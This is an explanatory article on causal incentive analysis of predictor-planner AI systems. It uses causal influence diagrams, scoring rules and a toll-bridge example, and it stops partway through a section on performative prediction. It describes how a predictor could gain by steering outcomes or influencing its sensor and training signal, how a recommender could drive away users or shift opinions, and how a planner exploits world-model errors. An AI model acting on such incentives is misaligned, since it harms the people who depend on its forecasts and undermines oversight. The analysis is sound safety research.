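# Causal Incentive Analysis of Predictor-Planner Systems

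## What is a predictor-planner system, and what does it mean for one part to have an incentive?

A predictor-planner system is an AI system in which a predictor estimates facts or future events and a planner uses those estimates to choose actions. A navigation app works roughly this way, with one component estimating travel times and another picking the route. In many robots and game-playing programs, the predictor also simulates how the world would respond to each action open to the planner. Researchers call such a predictor a world model. Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of what influences what in the system to work out whether the predictor or the planner would score better by influencing things its designers meant it only to observe.

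Suppose a city runs a toll bridge. Each night a forecasting program, the predictor, uses past traffic to estimate the probability that the bridge will jam the next morning. A second program, the planner, uses that forecast to set the morning's toll. A sensor then records whether the bridge jammed, and the city scores both programs on the sensor's reading.

### Why designers separate the two

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the world model from the planner in its notation. The world model contains the functions that infer the current state and predict the next one. The planner and its reward query those functions but are not part of the world model. A weather emulator can therefore be a complete simulator without a planner.

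Part of the appeal is that this design needs less labelled data. Recordings of the world are plentiful, but few are labelled with the action somebody took. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how a designer can train a predictive model on the unlabelled recordings and use the labelled ones for the step from prediction to action.

Prediction appeals to people who work on AI safety mainly because a system that is very good at it seems harmless. A designer can grade forecasts against what happened and keep improving their accuracy without deliberately rewarding the predictor for causing any outcome. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, say that question-answering systems have an advantage over systems that act because they do not affect the world directly and do not plan long-term. *Superintelligent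 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system of this kind, with a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit.

The designer limits what the planner can do. The bridge planner, for example, might only be able to choose among four permitted tolls. This is partly out of caution, and partly because a planner that searches hard over a learned model tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the bridge forecaster were a world model that estimated traffic for any toll but had learned only from mornings when the toll was between €2 and €8. Its estimate for a €90 toll would be little better than a guess, and a planner free to charge €90 would do so whenever the guess happened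 to make that toll look good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that exploitable errors like this are inevitable when the planner can choose from a rich enough class of policies. However, some conditions do rule out exploitation under a looser definition, and according to the paper, small, rare errors will probably matter little for safety in practice.

Accurate prediction also does not make a system safe by itself. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines language-model agents whose guardrails use a world model to predict unsafe consequences. The predictions could be unreliable, tying them more closely to the agent's decisions did not always help, and even reliable predictions sometimes failed to change what the agent did. Incentive analysis deals with a separate concern, that the predictor's own score might depend on how its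 forecasts affect the world.

### What counts as an incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, treat incentives as secondary objectives that arise from a goal and an environment together. Given a fixed way of scoring a component and a fixed environment, the component has an incentive to exploit whatever the best-scoring behaviour would exploit. "Incentive" here implies nothing about psychology, and saying that a predictor "gains" from something means that its expected score improves.

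An incentive may change when the goal or the environment changes. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pilot, who has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, which differs between an aeroplane and a helicopter. The method is attractive because the analyst doesn't need to know how the pilot or program works internally. The analyst assumes only that the pilot or program is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal, and Carey and colleagues accept that the resulting predictions will be imperfect.

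A learner can have an incentive for a behaviour without behaving that way. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is *present* when a behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour at a better than chance rate, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* when the learner actually behaves that way.

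Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. If some users are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away, because doing so would raise its accuracy. A learning algorithm will not learn to do this if it never detects the effect of its recommendations on who comes back. Even if it does detect the effect, it may still fail, because working out which recommendations drive people away could be too hard. A causal diagram shows only whether the incentive is present, not whether the algorithm will learn to act on it. Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally.

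Many predictors have frozen parameters once they are in use and receive no score, so it is unclear whether they can have incentives. In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues concede that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". But the system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so the fiction helps to predict its behaviour. The authors borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for this attitude, the intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent with a goal when doing so predicts its behaviour well.

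### Causal graphs and interventions

A single causal graph can represent both the goal and the environment. It has a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. In a textbook example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a burglar and a small earthquake each have an arrow into an alarm, and the alarm has an arrow into a call from the security company. An outside change to one node can affect the nodes downstream of it but not those upstream, so faking the call does not cause a burglary.

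Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that information can travel in both directions along an arrow in a causal graph, while influence travels only forward. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing the ground does not make it rain.

Pearl writes an outside change as do(X = x). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it using a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents in the graph and its own random term. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

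This can give a very different answer from merely observing that X = x. Suppose half of all mornings at the bridge are busy and half are quiet, and the forecaster tells them apart perfectly. The planner charges €8 on busy mornings and €2 on quiet ones. These are the chances of a jam:

| | Toll of €2 | Toll of €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Busy morning | 90% | 60% |
| Quiet morning | 10% | 5% |

The city's records will show jams on 60% of the €8 mornings and only 10% of the €2 mornings, as though high tolls caused jams. Now suppose an official sets the toll, A, by hand and ignores the forecast. Under do(A = 8), busy and quiet mornings both get the high toll, and the chance of a jam is ½ × 60% + ½ × 5% = 32.5%. Under do(A = 2), it is ½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%, so the high toll actually reduces jams. An incentive concerns how a score would change if a component behaved differently, which makes the interventional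 figures the relevant ones.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram, or CID, is a causal graph with decision-makers in it. It has three types of node:

- Decision nodes stand for choices. Diagrams usually show them as squares or rectangles.
- Utility nodes hold the scores that a decision-maker's choices are supposed to maximise. They appear as diamonds or octagons.
- Chance nodes cover everything else, and appear as circles or rounded boxes. *Agent Incentives* calls them structure nodes.

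An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often drawn as a dotted line. It marks something the decision-maker can observe before choosing.

A decision node has no function until it is given a policy, a rule that turns observations into a choice, perhaps with some randomness. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities. Once a policy is in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model and do() works as before. The formal tests for incentives consist mostly of tracing paths through the diagram.

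### Scoring a forecast

The predictor's utility node needs a scoring method, and a badly chosen one can distort the forecasts even when they don't influence the outcome. The standard remedy is a proper scoring rule. Let S(q; p) be the penalty a forecaster should expect if it believes the probability of a jam is p and reports q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the definition, under which a rule is proper if S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every p and q, so that no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Some of the literature flips the sign, so that higher scores are better.

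The best-known strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster who believes that a jam has probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 brings an expected penalty of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

Exaggerating to 0.9 brings

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

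Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give two terms for the Brier score that explain the gap. The expected penalty is always p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term, 0.21 here, comes from the event's uncertainty and does not depend on q. The second comes from reporting a probability q that differs from one's belief p, and it is zero only when q = p.

Training would favour overconfidence if the penalty were instead the absolute difference between q and y, a rule that looks just as reasonable. The expected penalty would then be 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This equals 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but 0.30 for a report of complete certainty.

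The Brier score is widely used for both AI and human forecasters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes it as the most common way to evaluate a forecaster's record and gives 0.25 as a baseline, the score for answering 50% to every question.

The arithmetic above assumed that p stays at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, state that proper scoring rules reward accurate reports provided that predictions cannot influence outcomes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that John McCarthy stated the same condition in a 1956 paper. They give traffic as an example where it fails, since a forecast of heavy traffic may lead drivers to take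 another route.

### The bridge as a diagram

At the bridge, the forecast reaches the traffic by way of the toll. The diagram for one morning has seven nodes and eight arrows:

- H → F: the predictor reads the traffic history H and issues a forecast F, the probability of a jam.
- H → T: commuters have habits, so past traffic bears on this morning's traffic T. Without this arrow the history would hold nothing worth learning.
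- F → A: the planner reads the forecast and sets the toll A.
- A → T: the toll changes how many drivers take the bridge.
- T → M: the sensor turns the traffic into a reading M, which is 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise.
- F → L and M → L: the predictor's loss L compares the forecast with the reading, here by the Brier score (F − M)².
- M → R: the planner's reward R depends on the reading, say 1 for a clear morning and 0 for a jam.

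F is the predictor's decision node, and the predictor's utility is the negative of L because a low loss is good. A is the planner's decision node, and R is the planner's utility. The remaining nodes, H, T and M, are chance nodes. The arrows H → F and F → A are information links.

Everitt and colleagues observe that a modeller usually has some freedom to merge or split variables when drawing a diagram. H combines the commuters' habits with the city's log of past traffic, but anyone worried about tampering with the log would want separate nodes. The lack of a direct arrow from T to L or R also matters, because it means the traffic affects both scores only through the sensor.

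With the diagram in place, the worry about influence becomes three questions, each of which applies to the predictor and to the planner.

The planner takes the forecast F as input, and the predictor takes the history H. H lies upstream of F, so tonight's forecast cannot alter it, and the predictor cannot gain tonight by influencing its own input. But tomorrow morning's traffic becomes part of the next night's history.

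We can also ask which part of the system gains by influencing the evaluator, meaning whatever produces the scores. In the bridge example, the evaluator is mainly the sensor and its reading M. The diagram already has the arrows for changing the reading by changing the traffic, but blinding the sensor would need a new arrow, such as one directly from A to M.

The diagram for a single morning has no node for the training signal, which is the data, scores and selection decisions that change a program's parameters. We therefore can't use it to determine who gains by influencing that signal. If the city retrains the forecaster every month on the latest readings, or runs several forecasters and keeps the one with the lowest loss, this morning's M and L help determine which forecaster runs next month.

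## How are incentives read off a causal influence diagram?

Whether a module gains by influencing its input or its evaluator depends on which paths run through the diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for finding out:

- Value of information: would the decision-maker score better if it saw this variable before choosing?
- Response incentive: does every optimal policy make the decision depend on this variable?
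- Value of control: would the decision-maker score better if it could also set this variable?
- Instrumental control incentive: does the decision-maker's own choice change its score by changing this variable?

Each concept has a definition in terms of expected utility and a test that uses only the diagram's arrows. All of them assume one decision-maker taking one decision, but the bridge has two, so analyzing it takes two passes.

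### Putting numbers behind the arrows

The bridge diagram shows that the toll affects the traffic, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds this detail by combining a causal influence diagram with a structural causal model. Every node has a random term, independent of the others, and every node except the decision has a function. In the bridge example, the traffic function would take the history, the toll and a random term for breakdowns, weather and anything else the city doesn't record.

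A policy, π, supplies the decision's function, and the model then assigns a probability to every combination of values. *Agent Incentives* writes U for the sum of the utility nodes and E_π[U] for its expected value under π. An optimal policy, π*, maximizes E_π[U]. Several policies can be optimal, so two of the definitions below impose a condition on every optimal policy.

Keeping the randomness in separate terms lets an analyst rerun the same morning with one thing changed. If the toll goes from €2 to €8 and every random term stays the same, the traffic function returns the traffic there would have been that morning with an €8 toll. In general, X_d is the value that variable X would have taken if the decision had been d.

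These models are used for much more than prediction. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists work that uses them to study AI systems that modify their own reward functions, and to define what it means for an AI system to be honest, deceptive or manipulative. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

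### Value of information and d-separation

A variable X has value of information if seeing it before choosing would raise the best score within reach. Let V*(X → D) be the highest expected utility available when an information link runs from X to the decision D, and V*(X ↛ D) the highest available without that link. The condition is

V*(X → D) > V*(X ↛ D).

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a fair coin. A player earns 1 for calling the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin first raises the player's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because nobody can look at the result of a choice before making it.

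Often the arrows alone are enough to show that a variable would be useless to observe. The tool for this is d-separation, a test of whether learning one variable could change the probabilities of another, given what the observer already knows. The analyst traces every route between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and looks at each node along the way. There are three patterns:

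- In a chain, X → Y → Z, information passes through Y unless the observer already knows Y. The bridge's traffic history helps to predict the sensor reading, but it adds nothing for somebody who already knows this morning's traffic.
- In a fork, X ← Y → Z, the common cause Y links its two effects unless the observer knows Y. The history links the forecast to the traffic in this way, quite apart from anything the toll does.
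- In a collider, X → Y ← Z, the rule is reversed. No information passes unless the observer knows Y or something downstream of it. In Pearl's alarm example, burglaries and earthquakes have nothing to do with each other. But once the alarm has gone off, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

A route between two variables is open if information can pass through every node on it. If no route between them is open, the variables are d-separated, which means they are independent whatever probabilities the model uses. If a route is open, some choice of probabilities makes them dependent.

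A single-decision diagram admits value of information for a variable X if X has value of information in at least one model with the diagram's arrows. For an X that is not downstream of the decision D, this holds exactly when an open route connects X to a utility node that D can affect, with D and all the decision-maker's other observations treated as known.

Everitt and colleagues describe how to do this by hand in their 2019 paper on single-decision diagrams. The analyst marks D and the other observations, starts at a utility node downstream of D, and follows the arrows backwards. The analyst may turn forwards at any unmarked node, and may turn backwards again on reaching a marked node, but may never pass straight through a marked node. Any variable reached this way could be worth observing, unless it is downstream of D.

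### Which inputs a grade predictor uses

*Agent Incentives* applies the tests to a university that predicts new applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The prediction is the decision and its accuracy is the utility. The predictor sees each applicant's high school and gender. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. Gender affects only the predictor's input.

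High school meets the criterion for value of information because an open route leads from it to the grade and on to accuracy. Gender does not, because its only route to accuracy runs through the prediction, which counts as known. Everitt and colleagues call an observation like gender nonrequisite, meaning that some optimal policy does not depend on it. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Here, that means deleting the arrow from gender to the prediction.

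The minimal reduction is what the test for response incentives needs. A policy responds to X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the random terms,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

so that changing X would have changed the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A diagram admits one exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D, meaning a path on which every arrow points forwards.

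High school has such a path to the prediction, and so does race, through high school. Adding race to the inputs would not improve the prediction, because race has no open path to the grade once the school is known. Race therefore has no value of information, but an optimal predictor may still score an applicant differently than it would have if the applicant's race had been different, even though the university deliberately left race out of the inputs.

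Carey and colleagues connect response incentives to counterfactual fairness, the requirement that changing a protected attribute should not change the decision. They prove that some optimal policy meets this requirement if and only if the attribute has no response incentive. An attribute can lack a response incentive and still be worth knowing. In one of their examples, a program estimates a driver's risk of an accident. Knowing the driver's age would help because age affects the risk, but no policy can respond to age because the program sees neither age nor anything that age influences.

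### Value of control

X has value of control if the decision-maker could do better by choosing how X behaves as well as making its usual decision. Let g be any replacement for the function that sets X, and U_g the utility that results. The condition is

max over π and g of E_π[U_g] > max over π of E_π[U].

A diagram admits value of control for any node X except D if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. In Carey's coin game, the coin's value of control is also 0.5, because a player who could place the coin heads up every time would always call it correctly.

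When a directed path from a variable to the utility runs through the decision, controlling that variable is valuable because it improves the decision-maker's information. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a fitness tracker's step count to recommend how many calories a person should eat. Its utility is the person's fitness. Getting the person to exercise more would improve fitness directly. Upgrading the tracker's firmware would improve it indirectly, because a more accurate step count allows a better recommendation.

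Now suppose the program also receives an estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone. Improving that estimate is pointless, since the program already has the step count. The full diagram has a directed path from the estimate through the recommendation to fitness, which would wrongly suggest that the estimate was worth controlling. The minimal reduction removes this path.

Things worth controlling and things worth observing are not always the same. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, so the program could learn something from them, but dirtying somebody's clothes would not improve their fitness.

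### Instrumental control incentives

Value of control does not depend on what the decision-maker can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program could not cause it. Counting this benefit as an incentive overstates what shapes the program's play.

An instrumental control incentive, or ICI, requires that the decision can actually reach the variable. Let U(X_d) be the utility that results when X takes the value it would have had under a different decision d, while the original decision stands in every other respect. There is an ICI on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some observation o with positive probability and some alternative decision d such that

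E_π*[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o].

In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues explain the formula by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the expected utility, there is an ICI on X.

This is easy to picture at the bridge, where the forecast already goes to two places. Take the predictor as the decision-maker, the traffic as X, and a planner with a fixed rule of charging €8 when the forecast is above 50% and €2 otherwise. On a busy morning, the chance of a jam is 60% at the high toll and 90% at the low one. The predictor's best forecast is 60%. It triggers the €8 toll, turns out to be exactly right, and brings an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. (A forecast of 50% or less would trigger the low toll and cost at least 0.25.)

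Now change only the planner's copy of the forecast, to 10%, and leave the scorer's copy at 60%. The toll falls to €2, the chance of a jam rises to 90%, and the expected penalty becomes

0.9 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.144 + 0.036 = 0.18.

Since 0.18 differs from 0.24, the predictor has an ICI on the traffic. It cannot exploit the difference here because it has only one forecast to give, and the best one is still accurate. An ICI means only that the score depends on the decision through the variable, so it does not imply that the decision-maker will do anything objectionable.

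The test on the diagram is simple. A single-decision diagram admits an ICI on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node:

D → … → X → … → U.

X may also be the utility node at the end of the path. The minimal reduction makes no difference, because a path that starts at D cannot return to it in a diagram without loops, and so cannot include the information links into D.

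The "only if" half of the theorem makes the test *sound*. Carey explains this as meaning that whenever the test rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every model with that diagram. The proof covers the two ways the path can be missing. If no directed path leads from D to X, changing the decision does not change X, so X_d = X and the two sides of the formula are equal. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, X may change but the utility does not, so the two sides are again equal.

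The "if" half makes the test *complete*, meaning that it rules out the incentive whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so. To prove this, Carey and colleagues take any diagram that has the path and construct a model with an ICI on X. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under a choice of 0, the utility would be 0.

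Because the test is complete, a designer whose system fails it knows that no other analysis of the same arrows could clear the system. The only ways forward are to change the diagram or to find out more about the numbers behind it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, and proves that this definition has the same graphical criteria as the ICI. An agent cannot cause an outcome, intentionally or otherwise, if no path leads to it from the agent's decision.

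### What the test does not establish

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In the bridge example, when the planner is the decision-maker, the diagram admits value of information for the forecast. But the €8 toll makes jams less likely on both busy and quiet mornings, so a planner rewarded for clear mornings should charge €8 every day, and its rule of charging €2 on quiet mornings is a poor one. The forecast therefore has no value to the planner.

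Changing one number in the example gives the forecast value of information, even though the arrows in the diagram stay the same. Suppose the €8 toll raises the chance of a jam on quiet mornings from 10% to 15%, because drivers hold up the barriers while they look for change. The best toll is then €8 on busy mornings and €2 on quiet ones. A planner with the forecast gets a clear bridge on 65% of mornings, compared with 62.5% for one that has to charge the same toll every day.

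The test also gives only a yes-or-no result and doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A path through which the toll changed the reward by one part in a million would look the same in the diagram as the path through the traffic. The Working Group post lists this as a limitation of graphical analysis.

Side effects do not count either. If no path leads from a variable to the decision-maker's utility, there is no ICI on that variable, even if the decision changes it under every optimal policy. *Agent Incentives* adopted the word "instrumental" partly for this reason. Earlier versions of the paper used only "control incentive", and *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that the longer name marks control as a means to an end rather than a side effect.

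At the bridge, the toll has a side effect on the predictor's loss. On a busy morning, a forecaster who knows the toll can achieve an expected penalty as low as 0.09 when the toll is €2 and jams are almost certain, but no lower than 0.24 when the toll is €8. Raising the toll therefore makes the morning harder to forecast, but the planner has no ICI on the predictor's loss because its reward does not depend on that loss. Analysing such side effects requires another concept, the *impact incentive*, which Carey's thesis introduces to cover influence on a variable whether or not that influence serves the decision-maker's utility.

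### The bridge, one decision at a time

To apply the tests to the bridge, we pick one module as the decision-maker and treat the other's rule as fixed, so the other's decision becomes an ordinary chance node. This is valid only if the other module would not adapt, which may not hold when both are learning.

In this analysis, the predictor chooses the forecast F to minimize its loss L, and the planner's toll A is simply a function of F. The predictor observes only the history H, and an open path runs from H through the traffic T and the sensor reading M to L. H is therefore worth observing, and the diagram admits a response incentive on it.

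The directed paths out of F decide which variables the predictor has reason to influence. One goes straight from F to L, which is how an honest forecaster earns its score. The other is

F → A → T → M → L.

The toll, the traffic and the reading all lie on the indirect path from F to L, so the diagram admits an ICI on each of them. The planner's reward R is also downstream of F, but no path leads from R to L, so R is a side effect for the predictor. The city could delete the arrow F → A by withholding the forecast until the morning was over. Only the direct path from F to L would then remain, and the three ICIs would disappear. The grade predictor's diagram already has no arrow from the prediction to the student's grade, so it admits no ICI on the grade.

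For the second pass, the toll A is the decision, the planner's reward R is the utility, and the forecast is a fixed function of the history. The forecast is worth observing because of the fork at H, which gives the open route

F ← H → T → M → R.

The raw history would also be worth observing, even for a planner that already has the forecast. A single probability of a jam may leave out a lot of information in the history, such as how strongly drivers react to a high toll. The diagram admits response incentives on both the forecast and the history, because the history affects the toll through the forecast.

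Only one directed path leads from the toll to the reward:

A → T → M → R.

The planner can therefore have an ICI on the traffic and on the reading. It has none on the forecast or the history, because both were settled before it chose the toll. This table gives the results for both passes, where "yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive:

| Variable | Predictor: value of control | Predictor: ICI | Planner: value of control | Planner: ICI |
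|---|---|---|---|---|
| History H | yes | no | yes | no |
| Forecast F | its decision | its decision | yes | no |
| Toll A | yes | yes | its decision | its decision |
| Traffic T | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reading M | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Predictor's loss L | yes (its utility) | yes (its utility) | no | no |
| Planner's reward R | no | no | yes (its utility) | yes (its utility) |

The city intended the planner to have an ICI on the traffic, since the toll is meant to prevent jams. The planner's ICI on the reading is harmless as long as clearing the traffic is the only way to change the reading. The predictor's ICIs are less welcome, because the city wanted a program that would forecast the traffic, and the diagram allows the program's score to depend on how its forecasts affect the traffic. A system that recommends articles can have a similar incentive if it gets more clicks by changing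 its readers' opinions.

The rows that have value of control but no ICI are harmless if the diagram is accurate. Either module would benefit from a different traffic history, but neither can change the past. But diagrams are approximations, and in the 2019 paper Everitt and colleagues warn that a decision-maker may find an influence that the designer left out. They mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, a possibility that an ordinary diagram of the game would omit. At the bridge, a forecasting program with permission to edit the traffic log might have an ICI on the log. Value of control shows where a missing arrow of this kind would matter.

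### Why the arrows must be causal

A graph can fit a set of records perfectly and still have its arrows pointing the wrong way. Carey gives the example of a lawn sprinkler that is on half the time. The sprinkler is on and the grass healthy in 45% of cases, the sprinkler is off and the grass unhealthy in another 45%, and the two mixed cases make up 5% each. An arrow in either direction between sprinkler and grass fits these figures. The two graphs differ only in their predictions about interventions. When the grass is healthy, the probability that the sprinkler is on is 90%. But transplanting healthy grass onto the lawn does not affect the sprinkler, so the probability that it is on stays at 50%.

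Much of the older literature on influence diagrams requires the arrows to give the right effects for each decision, but allows the links among other variables to be merely statistical. That is enough to calculate value of information, which depends only on the probabilities that follow from each policy. But an ICI depends on the route by which a decision affects the utility, so *Agent Incentives* requires every arrow to be causal. Carey and colleagues also cite an argument by Miller, Milli and Hardt that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

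A merely statistical diagram of the bridge would be misleading. Suppose an analyst reverses the arrow from traffic to reading and adds arrows from the toll and the history to the reading. With suitable numbers, the new diagram gives the right probability for every combination of traffic and reading at every toll, so no experiment with tolls would expose the mistake. Closing the approach road would expose it, because emptying the bridge changes the reading. Since no arrow leaves the traffic in the new diagram, the test would rule out an ICI on the traffic, even though the planner can affect its reward only by changing the traffic.

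## When does a predictor scored for accuracy gain by changing what it predicts?

A forecast can change the outcome without any planner, so long as people read it. Suppose the city switches off the toll program, charges everyone €4 and publishes the jam forecast each evening. Drivers read it and decide when to set off. If B stands for the drivers' plans, the forecast now reaches the predictor's loss by the path

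F → B → T → M → L

as well as by the direct arrow F → L. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the drivers' plans, the traffic and the sensor reading.

Everitt and colleagues draw the same structure for question-answering systems. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system trains on examples with known answers, no arrow leads from the system's answer to the correct one. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat whatever the classifier outputs. But if people act on the answer before anyone checks it, the diagram gains the path answer → world state → reward. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors pull out, the company goes bankrupt, and the system gets full reward for its accuracy.

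A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of heavy traffic tends to make that traffic less likely, because drivers take other routes.

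### A forecast that causes jams

Suppose the bridge's drivers make the forecast come true instead. When a jam looks likely, they all set off early to beat it and meet at the bridge. When it looks unlikely, they spread themselves over the morning. Publishing a jam probability of p makes the true probability

q = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5).

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, which here means q = p. The only such forecast is 0.5, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Announcing a jam with probability 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.10, because jams then occur on 90% of mornings, and the penalty is 0 on those mornings and 1 on the others.

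| Published forecast | True chance of a jam | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.226 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but properness assumes that the forecast doesn't change the probability of the outcome. If jams occurred on 90% of mornings regardless of the forecast, a forecast of 0.9 would have an expected penalty of 0.09 and would beat a forecast of 1. But publishing 0.9 lowers the chance of a jam to 82%, which makes jams harder to predict.

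The forecasts 0 and 1 receive the same penalty. The city would much rather have jams on 10% of mornings than on 90%, but the score does not favour the clear bridge.

### How strong the influence has to be

Let a be the strength of the influence, so that q = 0.5 + a(p − 0.5). Substituting this into the two terms of the expected Brier penalty, for the event's uncertainty and for the forecast's error, gives

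q(1 − q) = 0.25 − a²(p − 0.5)²

(p − q)² = (1 − a)²(p − 0.5)²

and adding the two lines gives

expected penalty = 0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)².

Moving the forecast away from 0.5 lowers the penalty by a²(p − 0.5)² because the mornings become more predictable, but raises it by (1 − a)²(p − 0.5)² because the forecast becomes wrong. The reduction is larger than the increase when a > 1 − a, or a > 1/2. The honest forecast of 0.5 is best when a is below 1/2, and forecasts of 0 and 1 are best when a is above 1/2. When a is exactly 1/2, every forecast has a penalty of 0.25.

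The ICI on the traffic appears at the same threshold. Suppose a = 0.8 and the scorer still receives the optimal forecast of 1, but the traffic responds as if the city had published 0.5. Jams then occur on half of all mornings, and the expected penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Starting from the other optimal forecast, 0, gives the same result, so the predictor has an ICI on the traffic. When a = 0.3, the arrows are the same but the best forecast is 0.5. The penalty is then (0.5 − 0)² or (0.5 − 1)², both 0.25, so the traffic doesn't affect the score and there is no ICI.

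Unfortunately, this threshold exists only because the self-consistent forecast is 0.5. Suppose it is some other probability c, so that q = c + a(p − c). When a is below 1/2, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is

p* = c + a(c − 0.5)/(1 − 2a),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.25, the best forecast is 80%. The true chance of a jam is then 72.5%, and the expected penalty is 0.205, compared with 0.21 for the self-consistent forecast. Even a weak influence now makes honesty slightly suboptimal. The reason is that the penalty for a small error grows with the square of the error, while the saving from a more predictable morning grows in proportion to the change. Only at 0.5, where uncertainty is at its peak, does a small change save almost nothing.

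A predictor can still gain by changing the outcome when drivers avoid predicted jams. Let c be 0.7 again, but let each extra percentage point in the forecast lower the true probability by a third of a point (a = −1/3). The forecast with the best expected score is now 66%, and the true chance of a jam is about 71%. The understated forecast attracts enough extra drivers to make a jam slightly more certain.

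### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because a published forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument by plotting the outcome against the forecast in a square, with both running from 0 to 1. Any continuous curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

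If the probability of an outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no accurate forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster of Covid-19 cases and a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. In their simplified version, social distancing always prevents the outbreak and an outbreak always happens without it, so every forecast is wrong.

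Hardt and Mendler-Dünner founded the modern field in 2020 with Juan Carlos Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. Their framework replaces the single forecast with a predictive model that has parameters θ, and replaces the line in Simon's square with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's expected loss on data from D. There are then two ways for a model to count as the best:

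- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. In symbols, θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) at θ = θ_PS.
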